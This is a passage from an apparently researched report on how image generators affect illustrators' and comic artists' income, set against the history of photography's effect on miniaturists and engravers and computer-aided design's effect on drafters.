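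The comics survey also doesn't separate comics from other work. Many comic artists take illustration jobs, and a cartoonist who lost a £400 magazine commission to Midjourney would count towards the 36% even if her publisher still paid the same page rate. Comic artists may therefore be as exposed as illustrators even if comics work itself is better protected.

There is less evidence on what comic artists earned. The French 20% fall covers a decade, and nobody has worked out how much of it came after 2022. A French survey on generative AI's effect on artists was still collecting answers in November 2026, according to Sutton (2026), in *IA génératives*. In the United States, The Beat notes that no survey of cartoonists has come near the size of the British one, and the Cartoonist Cooperative's figures for page rates date from 2022, so they can't show later changes.

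In Japan, the Freelance League found that about 12% of creatives had lost income to generative AI, but that figure combines manga artists with illustrators and other trades. The effect could be very different for a manga artist with a magazine series than for an assistant who draws backgrounds.

Corrêa de Brito argues that what British illustrators describe is also happening in Brazil. His evidence is that 89.2% of Brazilian companies in one survey encourage experiments with AI. Those companies may be using it for spreadsheets or customer service, so the figure is almost no evidence about comic artists' pay.

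Colourists may be the most exposed people in comics, and they are among the hardest to find in these figures. The Cité internationale de la bande dessinée et de l'image's *lettre aux auteurs no. 202 du 24 juillet 2026* (2026) asks French colourists to come forward for a survey that the colourist Albertine Ralenti is preparing with two universities, which will start by counting them.

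## Do established artists lose more than newcomers?

On freelance and picture-sharing sites, established artists seem to have been affected more than newcomers. After image generators arrived, Upwork designers with high past earnings lost a larger share of their income there than designers with low past earnings, and the busiest illustrators on Pixiv cut their uploads the most. In salaried jobs, the youngest workers seem to have done worst, though few of these workers are artists. Researchers measure how established someone is by past earnings, popularity, output or age, and someone who posts twelve drawings a month may never have sold one.

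### Two predictions

*GenAI and Creative Labor* (2026), in *Work and Occupations*, starts from what many people have thought, that creative work resists automation because it depends on judgement and expression. On that view, an established illustrator is fairly safe. An art director who has hired her ten times knows that she reads the brief and meets the deadline, and readers may recognise her style. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, like del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, expect pay for expertise to rise when software takes over only an occupation's simple tasks.

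The opposite prediction is that pay will fall because generators have taken over a hard task. Drawing a convincing hand takes years to learn, and clients used to pay for that skill. In *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) model two opposing effects on pay. Higher productivity raises it, while the growing number of people able to do the job lowers it.

Experiments on AI tools mostly support the second prediction. *Artly* (2026), a study of AI feedback for artists, notes that several experiments found larger gains for novices, although experts often still produced better work. Suppose a tool raises a novice's pictures from 40 to 70 out of 100 and an expert's from 80 to 85. The expert's lead, which allowed her to charge more, shrinks from 40 points to 15.

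Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) asked 219 professional and student artists to illustrate excerpts from novels, and found that extra effort improved the pictures less when the artists had AI help. This could hurt illustrators known for painstaking work, though the finding is about pictures, not fees.

### Past success gave no protection on Upwork

Hui and colleagues, whose study found lower earnings among Upwork's designers and artists, also split these freelancers by six measures of standing.

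| Measure of standing | Did higher-ranked freelancers lose more income? |
|---|---|
| Total past earnings on the site | Yes |
| Skill level that past clients had asked for | Yes |
| Success rate on past jobs | Yes |
| "Top Rated" badge | Possibly, but it could be chance |
| Hourly rate | Possibly, but it could be chance |
| Number of past jobs | No clear difference |

None of the six clearly protected anyone. Hui and colleagues overstate the extra loss when they write that each 1% of additional past earnings meant a further 3.3% fall in income. At that rate, a designer who had earned 31% more than another would have lost everything. Their formula relates logarithms, so the further 3.3% fall goes with past earnings about 2.7 times as high. INFORMS's press release for the study, *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), makes the same mistake with the figures for writers.

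The estimates imply that a designer who had earned $100 in total on the site lost almost none of her monthly income there, while one who had earned $1,000 lost about 8% and one who had earned $10,000 lost about 14%. These figures are rough because most of the monthly records are zeros. Some of the pattern is also unavoidable, because a freelancer who rarely got jobs before the generators arrived had few to lose.

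Hui and colleagues offer a few explanations. Successful freelancers charged more and didn't lower their prices much when a cheap substitute appeared. Less successful ones may have taken up the new tools sooner, or the successful ones may have specialised in jobs that generators do well. The data can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show who used AI.

A later study found that clients had come to care less about reputation, but in other kinds of work. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to March 2026. They measured how well freelancers' prices and profiles (their experience, qualifications and reviews) predicted how much work they got. After ChatGPT's release, profiles became 7.8% less important and prices 1.1% more important in the jobs most exposed to language models, such as translation,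 relative to unexposed jobs. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI*, the hiring advantage of a strong profile had shrunk by 10.3% by early 2026.

The study's index rates only what a language model can do, so graphic design and logo design score zero. Designers are therefore in the comparison group, and the study can't show whether their reputations lost value too.

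### Busy and popular artists posted less

Kim and colleagues sorted illustrators on Pixiv by how often they had posted before the NovelAI generator came out, and compared each group with comic artists sorted the same way.

| Illustrators, by earlier output | Pictures a month before | Change in uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | More than 12 | About −15% |
| Rest of the top half | 1 to 12 | −7% to −10% |
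| Bottom half | Up to 1 | +7% |

An illustrator at the edge of the top 1% posted nearly two fewer pictures a month, while one in the bottom half posted at most one extra picture in fourteen months. Kim and colleagues suggest that less experienced artists may have used AI for sketches or details, but they call this speculative.

Output is a poor measure of an artist's career, since someone who posts every other day might be a professional advertising her subscriptions or a student with long holidays. Links to selling sites are a closer measure, and uploads fell more among illustrators who had them (14.3%, against 9.4% for the rest). But this is weak evidence, because the larger fall reflects a rise in uploads among commercial comic artists.

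The study also covers only people who had posted before October 2022, so it leaves out human newcomers. Among those people, more recent arrivals were more likely to switch to generators, with odds about 20% higher for each year less on the site. Very few illustrators switched, however.

On the Chinese site Lofter, popular artists and those who also posted on other sites cut their activity more than others did after the site launched its image generator, according to *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*. This may be a sign of strength, because artists with followers on several sites can protest by leaving one, while a beginner with few followers has to stay. The featured artists in Lin's study of DeviantArt similarly posted far less there but nearly as much as before on Instagram.

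On average, artists on Graffiti Kingdom became more active after it banned generated pictures, but it is unclear whether popular artists accounted for the increase.

### Weaker sellers left the stock library

The stock library is the only place where the stronger artists seem to have kept their position. Goldberg and Lam (2025) took a rise in the quality score of new images made without AI as a sign that weaker sellers were leaving. But the score rose only 0.12 points on an average of 49.3, or about a quarter of 1%, and the same sellers might have uploaded fewer and better pictures. The human-made part of the market also did not become less concentrated, which suggests that its biggest sellers kept their share of what was left.

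Weaker sellers can also be long-established ones. For example, a generator may replace a photographer who has been on the site for fifteen years and has 4,000 pictures of handshakes.

Pricing may explain the difference from Upwork. Every picture in the library has the same price, so an established seller has no premium to lose. On Upwork, a designer with a good reputation can charge more, but her higher price puts her at a disadvantage when clients stop caring about the difference between her work and that of cheaper designers.

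### Why young employees can lose most

Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, cite payroll research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found sizeable relative falls in employment in the American occupations most exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release. Workers aged 22 to 25 lost most. Other economists attribute the drop in entry-level hiring to the wider economy. The exposed jobs are mostly ones that a language model can help with, so the finding is little direct evidence about illustrators, though Palmedo and colleagues saw a similar pattern among young graduates in publishing, film and music.

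Companies also change what junior jobs involve. Wang and colleagues analysed 9.4 million American job adverts from January 2021 to June 2025. For senior posts, employers mostly changed which kinds of job they advertised, while for junior posts they also changed the tasks within each job. So a studio might still advertise for a junior artist but want someone to correct generated props instead of drawing them.

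Young employees are vulnerable because they start with routine work. WashU's *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market* explains that many occupations work like an apprenticeship, with juniors moving on to harder tasks later. For example, a games studio might employ one senior artist and two juniors who draw barrels, doors and trees. If a generator took over half of the juniors' work, the studio wouldn't replace the next junior who left. The senior artist would keep her salary because somebody has to decide what the game looks like.

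A client who hires freelancers can choose a different illustrator for every job. Suppose he pays an established illustrator £500 when a beginner would charge £200, because the better picture is worth £300 more to him. If a generator lets the beginner close two-thirds of that gap in quality while still charging £200, the better picture is worth only £100 more, and the established illustrator can charge at most £300, 40% less than before.

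Companies can therefore hire fewer beginners while clients pay less for experience. The two trends may reinforce each other, since a graduate who can't get a studio job may end up on a freelance site, undercutting the people who trained her. The beginner in the example may not get her £200 for long either, because she now competes with everyone who has the same software, including the client.

### The missing middle

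Another possibility is that the best artists keep their work, generators take over the cheapest jobs, and the competent illustrators in between lose out. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, build a mathematical model in which this happens. Each creator's skill sets the quality of what she makes by hand, and better work takes her more effort. A generator makes pictures for almost nothing, but only up to a fixed quality. Each creator draws by hand, uses the generator or quits, depending on which pays best.

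An invented example shows why artists of middling skill leave the market. Suppose a generator makes pictures of quality 60 out of 100, and competition has pushed their price down to £20. Clients will pay £5 more for each point above 60. For simplicity, assume a hand-drawn picture takes £150 worth of the artist's time, whatever its quality.

| Quality of the hand-drawn picture | Price | Left after the artist's time |
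|---|---|---|
| 65 | £45 | −£105 |
| 80 | £120 | −£30 |
| 90 | £170 | £20 |
| 100 | £220 | £70 |

Nobody can make a living from hand-drawn pictures whose quality falls between 60, the generator's level, and 86. Clients agree that an artist at 80 is clearly better than the generator, but the improvement isn't worth a day's wages to them. She can use the generator and sell work at 60 like everyone else, or leave the profession. Zhang and Zhang call the range between 60 and 86 the "middle-class hollow".

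The conclusion depends heavily on the generator's ceiling staying fixed. If it rises to 80 and the price of generated work stays at £20, the break-even point moves to 106, and even a perfect artist can't cover her time. Generators have improved a lot since 2022, so the model may understate the losses of the most skilled artists. It probably overstates the losses of artists whose clients value something other than quality, such as trust or a familiar name, because creators in its basic version differ only in skill.

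Zhang and Zhang test the idea by simulating 50 human creators rather than using data on real ones. They chose settings that would let some but not all of the humans survive, so the survival of a few follows from that choice.

No study of real artists has yet confirmed the missing middle, the idea that artists in the middle lose more than those at either end. On Pixiv, illustrators with middling output cut back less than the most prolific ones. Hui and colleagues' method can't detect a dip in the middle among designers, because it assumes that losses rise or fall steadily with past earnings.

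### Copying a named artist's style

Image generators can harm established artists more than newcomers by imitating their style. The generators learned from pictures and their captions, so if an artist's name appears beside hundreds of pictures online, a user can type the name and get something in that style. A beginner with a dozen drawings online has little for a program to copy. In 2022 the Polish fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski found that people were using his name in prompts more often than Picasso's. He worried that searches for his work would soon turn up mostly imitations.

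Copyright law generally protects particular pictures, not styles, so artists have few remedies when their style is imitated. Kim and colleagues think the amount of generated fan art varied between franchises partly because some owners, such as Disney, enforce their rights strictly. Other reasons include the number of pictures available for training and whether somebody had built a special model for the franchise. An individual illustrator may have a recognisable style and a large online portfolio, but she lacks Disney's legal resources.

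Demand for imitation is clearly large. When GPT-4o's image feature came out, people used it to redraw their photographs in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT had gained a million users in an hour. Megumi Ishitani, a director of the anime series *One Piece*, said that this treated Ghibli "so cheaply". Very few of those new users would have paid an animator to redraw their photos, so most of them don't represent lost commissions, but an illustrator who sells cartoon portraits of families has more reason to worry about losing work.

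How much established artists lose probably depends on whether clients want work by a particular artist or only work in that artist's style. A publisher that wants a famous illustrator's name on the cover still has to hire her, but a company that only wants its packaging to resemble her work can use an image generator instead, unless it fears bad publicity or a lawsuit.

### How much of this is about income?

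Of the studies that compare established artists with newcomers, only the one by Hui and colleagues measures earnings, and its data end in April 2023. It also ranks people only by their past earnings on Upwork. An illustrator who has sptwenty years on book covers but has no Upwork profile is left out, and an equally experienced one who has just joined the site counts as a beginner.

Established illustrators also have income that freelance sites don't record, such as royalties, repeat licences and work from clients who contact them directly, which can soften a fall in commissions. But they could lose far more than Upwork's records suggest if clients who used to license their style for advertising now generate images in that style instead.

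*Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* argues that the technology may change how artists work before it changes who gains and who loses, and that those gains and losses will depend on licensing, attribution and platform rules. These three factors matter most to artists with a reputation and a back catalogue. The evidence so far is good enough to reject the idea that a strong record protects freelancers, but not to estimate how much established illustrators have lost.

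## What did photography do to painters and engravers?

Image generators reached the public only four years ago, so no one can yet study their effect over an artist's whole career. Researchers can do that for photography, which became public in 1839, when the French government published Louis Daguerre's process for fixing an image on a silvered plate. Some painters and engravers of the time recorded what they did next, but few recorded what they earned, so the evidence is mostly exhibition counts, prices and memoirs.

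Photography clearly left many portrait miniaturists and wood engravers worse off. There are too few figures to say how painters in general fared, though people often say that photography freed painting from copying nature and left painters no worse off.

### Portrait miniatures

Portrait miniatures were small likenesses, usually painted in watercolour on ivory, that their owners could carry or post. Lester notes in *The Renaissance of Miniature Painting* that people used them much as they use photographs today, and that some royal marriage negotiations went ahead only after the suitor had studied a miniature of the bride. Daguerreotypes, the pictures made by Daguerre's process, were also small and easy to carry, and they gave the exact likeness that most of the miniaturists' customers were paying for.

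A photographic portrait also took much less of the customer's time. A miniaturist usually needed several long sittings. The first daguerreotypes needed minutes of stillness in bright light, too long for a good portrait, but better lenses and chemicals cut this to under a minute in the early 1840s.

Painted miniatures also cost much more than daguerreotypes. Henry Colton Shumway, a New York miniaturist, sold pictures for $300 at the height of his career. Most of his rivals surely charged far less, but by the 1850s many American studios took daguerreotypes for a dollar or two.

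In Paris, photography stayed expensive for longer. According to *Creative Photography*, Helmut Gernsheim's history of the medium, the usual charge for one large photographic portrait was 50 to 100 francs. In 1854 the photographer A. E. Disdéri patented a way to take several small portraits on one plate, and sold a dozen for 20 francs, or less than 2 francs each. These cartes de visite, mounted on card the size of a visiting card, became a craze in 1859. A photographer who had been charging 75 francs for a portrait now needed nearly four customers, each buying a dozen, to take in the same money. Some photographers disliked the mass production and retired, so cheap photography pushed out some photographers as well as painters.

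The middle and lower middle classes could afford portraits for the first time, so many of Disdéri's customers would never have commissioned a miniature. The growth of photography is therefore a poor measure of what miniaturists lost. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that by 1861 about 33,000 people in Paris made a living from photography and photographic supplies. That would be about one Parisian in fifty, which seems high. Very few of these workers can have been former miniaturists.

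The number of miniatures shown at the Royal Academy's annual exhibition in London is a better measure of the decline. It fell by about 90%, from more than 300 in 1830 to 33 in 1870. Quennell (1982), in *The English Miniature*, gives a figure of over 200, by some thirty artists, for the first year of Queen Victoria's reign. If the counts are comparable, roughly a third of the fall came before Daguerre's process became public.

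Historians also disagree about when the fashion ended. Lester says miniatures were rare at the Academy by the late 1850s, while Quennell says they began to lose popularity only in the 1860s. Artists who exhibited at the Academy were probably among the more successful, so miniaturists in provincial towns may have lost their sitters earlier. Exhibition counts also don't measure income, because a miniaturist could stop exhibiting and still have private clients.

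Photography probably took a larger share of women's work than of men's. Women were a minority of professional miniaturists, but those who painted portraits relied on miniatures much more than men did. The Royal Academy Chronicle, a history of the exhibition, reports that in 1812 miniatures made up 20 of the 31 portraits women showed, nearly double the share among all exhibitors.

Some miniaturists took up photography. Henry Collen, whom Queen Victoria had appointed as her miniature painter, became London's first professional calotypist, a photographer who printed on paper from a paper negative. Others hand-coloured early photographs, which were black and white, because many sitters wanted pink cheeks. Shumway did this, and Lester says many other miniaturists had no other way to make a living. Fine Books & Collections' *Creative Destruction and the Photography Revolution* says most American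 portrait painters became colourists, though that would be hard to establish without a count.

Colouring photographs kept painters in work, but they may have had to work much faster to earn the same income. As an invented example, suppose a miniaturist had painted 30 portraits a year at $50 each, earning $1,500. If a studio paid her $1 for each photograph she tinted, she would have to tint 1,500 a year, or five every working day, to earn as much. The studio would also have the customers, so she could no longer set her own price.

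### Why engravers did well at first

Engravers copied other artists' pictures onto metal plates or wooden blocks so that printers could reproduce them. They prospered for decades after photography was introduced in 1839, even though a camera copies more exactly than a person can. *Graphic Versus Photographic in the Nineteenth-Century Reproduction* (Fawcett, 1986) describes the 1840s and 1850s as boom years for prints of paintings. The dealer Ernest Gambart imported £20,000 worth in 1845. Leading engravers earned high fees. The Frenchman Louis Henriquel-Dupont could spend six years on a single copperplate, and his publisher still made a good profit on it.

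At first, photographs couldn't replace engravings. Early emulsions were insensitive to over half the colours in a painting, prints tended to fade, and printers couldn't print photographs together with text. An engraving photographed better than the painting it copied, so publishers sometimes photographed the engraving instead, which for a while gave people another reason to want engravings.

Some engravers were losing money for reasons that had little to do with photography. A group of leading English engravers spent nearly two decades engraving pictures in the National Gallery at their own expense. The series failed in 1845 with only 29 plates finished. The engravers worked in pure line on metal, which was slow, and publishers had found cheaper methods.

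Wood engraving was one of those cheaper methods. A wooden block could be made the same height as the type, so a printer could print pictures and words together. When the *Illustrated London News* began in 1842, it published a view of London that nineteen engravers had cut on sixty blocks bolted together. Commonplace's *photography in engraving on wood* describes many engravers entering the trade to meet demand from such papers, and forming large firms that divided the labour to work faster. In 1858, *The History of Wood-Engraving* in the *English Woman's Journal* advised readers that the trade offered a clear path to "competency, and often to affluence."

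According to COVE's *Wood Engraving Technology Dominates the Victorian Illustrated Book*, wood engravings made up over a quarter of the pictures in British illustrated books between 1850 and 1880.

Photography also made wood engravers more useful. Wagner's history of how American engravers trained, *Graver, the Brush, and the Ruling Machine* (1995), explains that inventors patented ways to print a photograph onto the block in 1857 and 1859. Once these became common some years later, an engraver could copy a painting or photograph without anyone redrawing it on the wood. From 1877, engravers in the "New School" used tiny dots and lines to imitate brushstrokes and shades of grey. *Century Magazine* sent one of them, Timothy Cole, to Europe in 1883 to engrave Old Masters, and its readers loved the results.

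William Linton, a British engraver who had moved to New York, thought such imitation betrayed the craft. *The Future of Wood-Engraving*, an 1898 article in the art magazine *The Studio*, blamed the imitation for the trade's collapse, because exact copying was what photography did best. That blame seems unfair to the New School, since photographic methods soon replaced simple line engraving too.

### The halftone

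The line block and the halftone, both photographic methods, ended most of the engravers' work. A line block is a metal plate, made with a camera and acid, that reproduces a black-and-white drawing. A halftone reproduces greys as dots, which are made by photographing the picture through a fine screen. Both can be printed alongside type. *The Studio* estimated that these blocks could do in hours what took engravers many days.

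Wagner's figures for the United States show how quickly the trade declined.

| Date | American wood engravers |
|---|---|
| 1870 | About 400 in work, and the number was rising fast |
| 1880s | The best earned about $40 a week |
| 1893 | A full-page engraving cost $300, and a halftone less than $20 |
| 1894 | The publisher Harper's had dismissed about half its engravers |
| 1900 | 145 firms remained, mostly doing advertising and catalogue work |

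The figures for 1870 and 1900 aren't comparable, because one counts people and the other counts firms, some of which may have been very small. The prices are more useful. At $40 a week, $300 would pay a top engraver for seven and a half weeks, and $20 would pay him for half a week. To match the halftone, he would have had to finish a full page in two or three days, with nothing for the wood, the workshop or the employer's profit. He could not have cut his pay enough to close this gap and still made a living.

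Readers complained that halftones looked grey and lifeless. Publishers used them anyway, partly because the magazines were in a price war and partly because artists wanted accurate copies of their work.

Engravers trained for years, so the change was especially hard on the youngest. Hiram Merrill, a wheelwright's son who wanted to be a painter, chose engraving because people told him it paid well. He began a four-year apprenticeship in Boston in 1882, at $2 a week, and joined Harper's in New York in 1890. By 1894, half of his department had gone. Cooper Union, a New York college where over 200 women had learned engraving by 1880, stopped teaching wood engraving in 1890 and taught pen drawing for photographic reproduction instead.

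Merrill stayed in work by learning to retouch halftone plates, since the early ones needed skilled workers to darken some areas and cut out others. He and his colleagues found this dull and missed the company of the old workshop. Alice Barber Stephens, who had engraved for about twenty years, worked as a book and magazine illustrator for another thirty. William Closson turned to painting. Many others had to leave the arts, and Wagner writes that even some very skilled engravers never found steady work again. Historians know most about the engravers who did well, so the named cases probably make the change look easier than it was.

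In Britain the change came at about the same time. COVE's *Wood Engraving Industry Replaced by Photomechanical Processes* reports that engraving firms went bankrupt in the 1890s. It quotes the social investigator Charles Booth, who surveyed London's trades at the time, as saying that "no other occupation has suffered more." One of the firms owed Clemence Housman £100 in wages when she lost her job there. She found other work engraving for publishers of fine books, thanks to her skill and to her brother, who designed books.

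People who printed from engraved metal plates also lost work to photography. Booth found in *Life and Labour of the People in London* that little copperplate printing for books remained. Copperplate printers on piece rates usually made 25 to 35 shillings a week, and some made only 17 or 18 in the slack season, while the union minimum for typesetters was 38.

### Magazine illustrators

The same inventions were good for illustrators at first. Before photographic blocks, someone drew the picture on the wood, and the engraver destroyed the drawing by cutting it. The print depended on how well the engraver had interpreted the drawing. With the new blocks, illustrators could keep their originals, and the prints were much closer to what they had drawn.

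Halftones also made illustrators cheaper to use, even if their fees stayed the same. Suppose an illustrator charged $50 for a full-page picture. The page would cost the magazine $350 with a $300 engraving but $70 with a $20 halftone, so the magazine could print five pictures for the old price of one. Editors probably didn't want that many, and in a price war magazines would pass some of the saving on to readers. But illustrators would be paid for any extra pictures, while engravers would not.

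Halftone printing was a problem for illustrators because it could reproduce a photograph as easily as a drawing. NC State University's *History of Periodical Illustration* shows an early example, a photograph of a lion that the British weekly *The Graphic* printed in September 1885. Artists who sketched news events were the most at risk of being replaced by photographs, because readers wanted to know what had happened. Courtroom artists kept getting work where judges banned cameras.

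Illustrators of stories and advertisements lasted much longer. In the 1950s, about sixty years after the halftone ruined the engravers, leading American magazines still paid illustrators the high fees that Today's Inspiration described. By then photographers could work in colour, and magazines were printing more of their pictures. *The Saturday Evening Post*, for which Norman Rockwell had painted covers since 1916, moved mostly to photographs in the early 1960s and closed in 1969.

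Photography was only one reason magazine illustrators lost work, because television was also taking the magazines' advertisers. When a magazine closed, its illustrators lost that work whether or not it had switched to photographs. Illustration regained some of its space from the mid-1960s, as Heller recalled, often with pictures that expressed ideas a camera couldn't easily capture. Editors who wanted such pictures wouldn't necessarily hire an illustrator who had spent twenty years painting realistic couples for romance stories.

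### Were painters as a whole worse off?

Counting painters isn't enough to show how photography affected painters and engravers. Victorian London, a website that reprints nineteenth-century writing, gives a census figure of 9,148 artists in Great Britain in about 1851, but one count can't show a trend. Even a good series of counts would be hard to interpret, because a miniaturist who took up photography might earn more but no longer be counted as an artist, while a painter who had lost half her sitters would still be counted.

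Exhibition records are fuller. *Modernization and rural imagery at the Paris Salon* (Greenwald, 2019) uses data on more than 140,000 works that artists showed in Paris during the nineteenth century. But the number of pictures at the Salon, the official exhibition, depended on the jury and the wall space as well as on how many painters were working, and many exhibited pictures never sold. Sale prices survive mainly for painters whom dealers and historians cared about, so an average would miss portraitists who gave up painting for other work.

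A few painters did very well. Fawcett writes that the English animal painter Edwin Landseer made a fortune by painting pictures for engravers to copy. Print sales brought in money long after he had finished a painting. He sold the public stories and sentiment, which no photographer could offer in the 1840s. Painters who made cheap likenesses of shopkeepers, however, competed directly with the camera.

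### Did photography free painting?

Several writers argue that photography pushed painters towards modern art. *Dream machine* says that photography "liberated painting from the burden of representation". The computer scientist Aaron Hertzmann, in *Can Computers Create Art?* (2018), calls photography one of the major catalysts of modern art, because painters who could no longer compete on realism looked for something else to do. He draws a hopeful lesson from this for artists facing AI.

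The argument is plausible. Painters including Degas and Cézanne worked from photographs, and the Impressionists held their first exhibition in 1874 in a studio that the photographer Nadar had just left. But French painting was also changing for other reasons. Private galleries were becoming more independent, which gave painters another way to reach buyers if the Salon rejected them. Greenwald found that access to the countryside, through artists' colonies and cheap trains from Paris, had the clearest effect on how many landscapes and rural scenes painters produced. Her study is about what they painted, so photography may still have influenced how they painted.

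Even if photography did cause modern art, and so was good for painting as a whole, the painters who benefited were mostly not the ones who had lost work. Claude Monet was born in 1840, the year after Daguerre's process became public. By the 1874 exhibition, Shumway was 66 and Collen was 76.

Wood engraving survived in the same way. Between the two world wars, artists and small private presses took it up again as an art, and the artist often both designed the picture and cut the block. Magazines no longer needed hundreds of people to copy other artists' work overnight, and the revival didn't bring those jobs back.

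Miniature painting has done even better by some measures. In 1863 the South Kensington Museum in London tried to revive it with a large exhibition, but failed. A new Society of Miniature Painters succeeded in 1896, after the deaths of Collen in 1879 and Shumway in 1884. *Modern Miniatures*, a 1918 article in *The Studio*, complained that the public still judged miniatures by how closely they resembled photographs. The society's annual show now has around 700 works, more than twice as many as the miniatures at the Royal Academy in 1830, although today's include landscapes and wildlife. A portrait by one of its leading members can cost nearly £2,000.

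## What did computer-aided design do to drafters, and which earlier case fits image generators better?

Wood engravers lost most of their trade within about fifteen years of magazines adopting halftone printing. Drafters, who turn engineers' and architects' sketches into exact technical drawings, kept nearly all their jobs for twenty years after computers began to replace the drawing board. Typesetters lost 60% of their jobs in twelve years. In all three trades a new tool made the work much cheaper, and the biggest difference between them was who ended up using the tool.

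### From drawing board to screen

A drafter's drawing has to show a builder or machinist exactly what to make, down to the materials and the number of bolts. Drafters traditionally worked at a drawing board with pencils, pens, compasses and triangles, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2004 careers handbook. They also lettered every note and dimension by hand. If an architect moved a window, somebody had to scrape it off the plan, the front view and any cross-section that showed it, then redraw it on each sheet. A second version of the design often meant starting a new sheet.

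With computer-aided design (CAD), a drafter draws on a screen and the computer stores the drawing. She can type the lettering, move a window, copy a sheet and save a variation in minutes, but she still has to know what the drawing should show.

Suppose a set of plans takes 100 hours by hand: 30 to work out what to draw and 70 for drawing, lettering and corrections. If CAD halves those 70 hours, the set takes 65 hours in total, and the firm needs 35% fewer drafters unless it wants about 54% more drawings.

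The first CAD programs threatened few drafters. Thomasnet (2001), a trade publication, traces drawing on a screen to Sketchpad, a program Ivan Sutherland wrote at MIT in 1963 that let drafters draw with a light pen. Car, aircraft and electronics companies adopted CAD first, and other firms followed once it ran on desktop computers. By 2004 almost every drafting office used it.

Engineers expected large savings. Davidson wrote in *Computer Graphics Design* (1983) that one person could do work that had needed several by hand, and that companies should retrain their experienced drafters. Yet the United States had 307,000 drafting jobs in 1979 and 296,000 in 2000, a fall of only 4%. Either companies ordered several times as many drawings, or the saving was much smaller than Davidson thought. Both are probably partly true, since people ask for more corrections when they are easier to make.

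### What the forecasters expected

The US government's forecasts for drafters changed sharply in the early 1980s. In *Occupational employment growth through 1990*, Carey (1981) forecast 41% to 52% more drafters by 1990. Two years later, in *Occupational employment projections through 1995*, Silvestri, Lukasiewicz and Einstein (1983) wrote that CAD would make growth "virtually nil". The last forecast in this table comes from CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook for Drafters*, which copies an old edition of the official handbook. The 2025 count comes from the latest edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Drafters*.

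| Starting year | Drafting jobs then | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 293,000 | 412,000 to 446,000 in 1990 | 319,000 in 1988 |
| 1982 | 302,000 | 318,000 in 1995 | 315,000 in 1995 |
| 1984 | 326,000 | 367,000 in 1995 | 315,000 in 1995 |
| 1988 | 319,000 | 358,000 in 2000 | 296,000 in 2000 |
| 2016 | 207,700 | 222,200 in 2026 | 180,200 in 2025 |

Only the pessimistic 1983 forecast came close, and the government replaced it with a more optimistic one almost immediately. Official forecasters also predicted a decline for only 32 of the 106 larger occupations that shrank between 1988 and 2000. That is another reason to doubt the official forecast that the number of fine artists will fall by only 3% by 2035.

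Government economists later reran two of these forecasts with hindsight, which helps separate the effect of CAD from changes in the industries that employ drafters. The forecast for 1995 was 17% too high, but the error shrank to 3% when the economists used each industry's actual size. The forecasters had therefore judged the effect of CAD about right and had mainly failed to foresee how badly manufacturing would do.

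The forecast for 2000 was 21% too high. Using the true industry sizes made the error slightly larger, but using the true share of drafters among each industry's workers instead cut it to 6%. So by the late 1990s, companies were employing noticeably fewer drafters relative to their other staff, as one would expect from CAD.

The table does not show a break in the data between 2000, with 296,000 drafting jobs, and 2002, when the official count was 216,000. A recession explains some of that drop, but the government also changed how it classified occupations at about that time. Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, warned that such changes can severely disrupt comparisons over time. Comparing dates on the same side of the break is safer. Drafting jobs fell 4% from 1979 to 2000 and 17% from 2002 to 2025.

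### Building booms, engineers and work sent abroad

Drafting jobs rise and fall with construction. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2008) counted 253,000 of them in 2006, at the height of the American housing boom, 37,000 more than in 2002. There were still 251,900 in 2008, according to Athens Technical College's *Drafting Technology*, but 205,100 in 2010, according to an older edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Drafters*. Nearly a fifth of the jobs disappeared in two years. Almost every office already had CAD, so the building crash must explain most of the loss.

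Drafting jobs didn't return when construction recovered, and by 2025 there were 29% fewer than in 2006. The losses varied widely by specialty. The 2008 estimates apply Athens Technical College's percentages to its total.

| Type of drafter | Jobs in 2008 | Jobs in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural and civil | about 118,000 | 104,100 | −12% |
| Mechanical | about 78,000 | 42,100 | −46% |
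| Electrical and electronics | about 33,000 | 18,900 | −42% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects many types of drafting to decline because of CAD and building information modelling, in which architects, engineers and builders share a digital model of the whole building. These tools let engineers and architects do many of the drafters' tasks themselves. Architectural and civil drafters are better protected because they do more of their work early in the design.

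For the first decade or two, CAD mostly made drafters faster. Later it became easy enough to use that engineers, the drafters' customers, could make their own drawings.

CAD also made it easy to send drafting to countries with lower wages, because the drawings were now files. The official figures don't separate the jobs sent abroad from the ones that engineers absorbed. Some of the fall in mechanical drafting jobs must also come from factories closing or moving abroad.

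### Pay and skill

The drafters who remained did reasonably well. Their median pay in May 2025 was $68,090, a third more than the $50,980 for all American employees. Mechanical drafters earned $40,730 in 2002, or about $73,000 in 2025 prices, and $71,550 in 2025. After inflation, pay for architectural and civil drafters was also about the same as in 2002, while electrical drafters gained about 5%.

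These medians leave out the drafters who lost their jobs. If the least skilled left first, that should have raised the median, but it barely moved, so a drafter of a given skill may well have earned less in 2025 than an equally skilled one did in 2002.

Scholars have disagreed for decades about whether machines deskill work like drafting. The American writer Harry Braverman and others argued in the 1970s and 1980s that managers use machines to take skill and control away from workers. Other researchers thought workers would lose craft skills but need more understanding of the whole process. Giordano (1992), in *Automation and the Design Process*, expected drafting and design to change perhaps more than any other automated work.

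Computer-aided design (CAD) took away nearly all the value of a steady hand and beautiful lettering, but knowledge of building methods and engineering standards kept its value. The Bureau noted in 2004 that CAD users still needed what traditional drafters knew, and it expected the technology to hurt less skilled drafters. Vault, a careers site, adds that some drafters have begun to take over tasks from engineers and architects, so work has moved in both directions between these occupations.

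### Typesetters and paste-up artists

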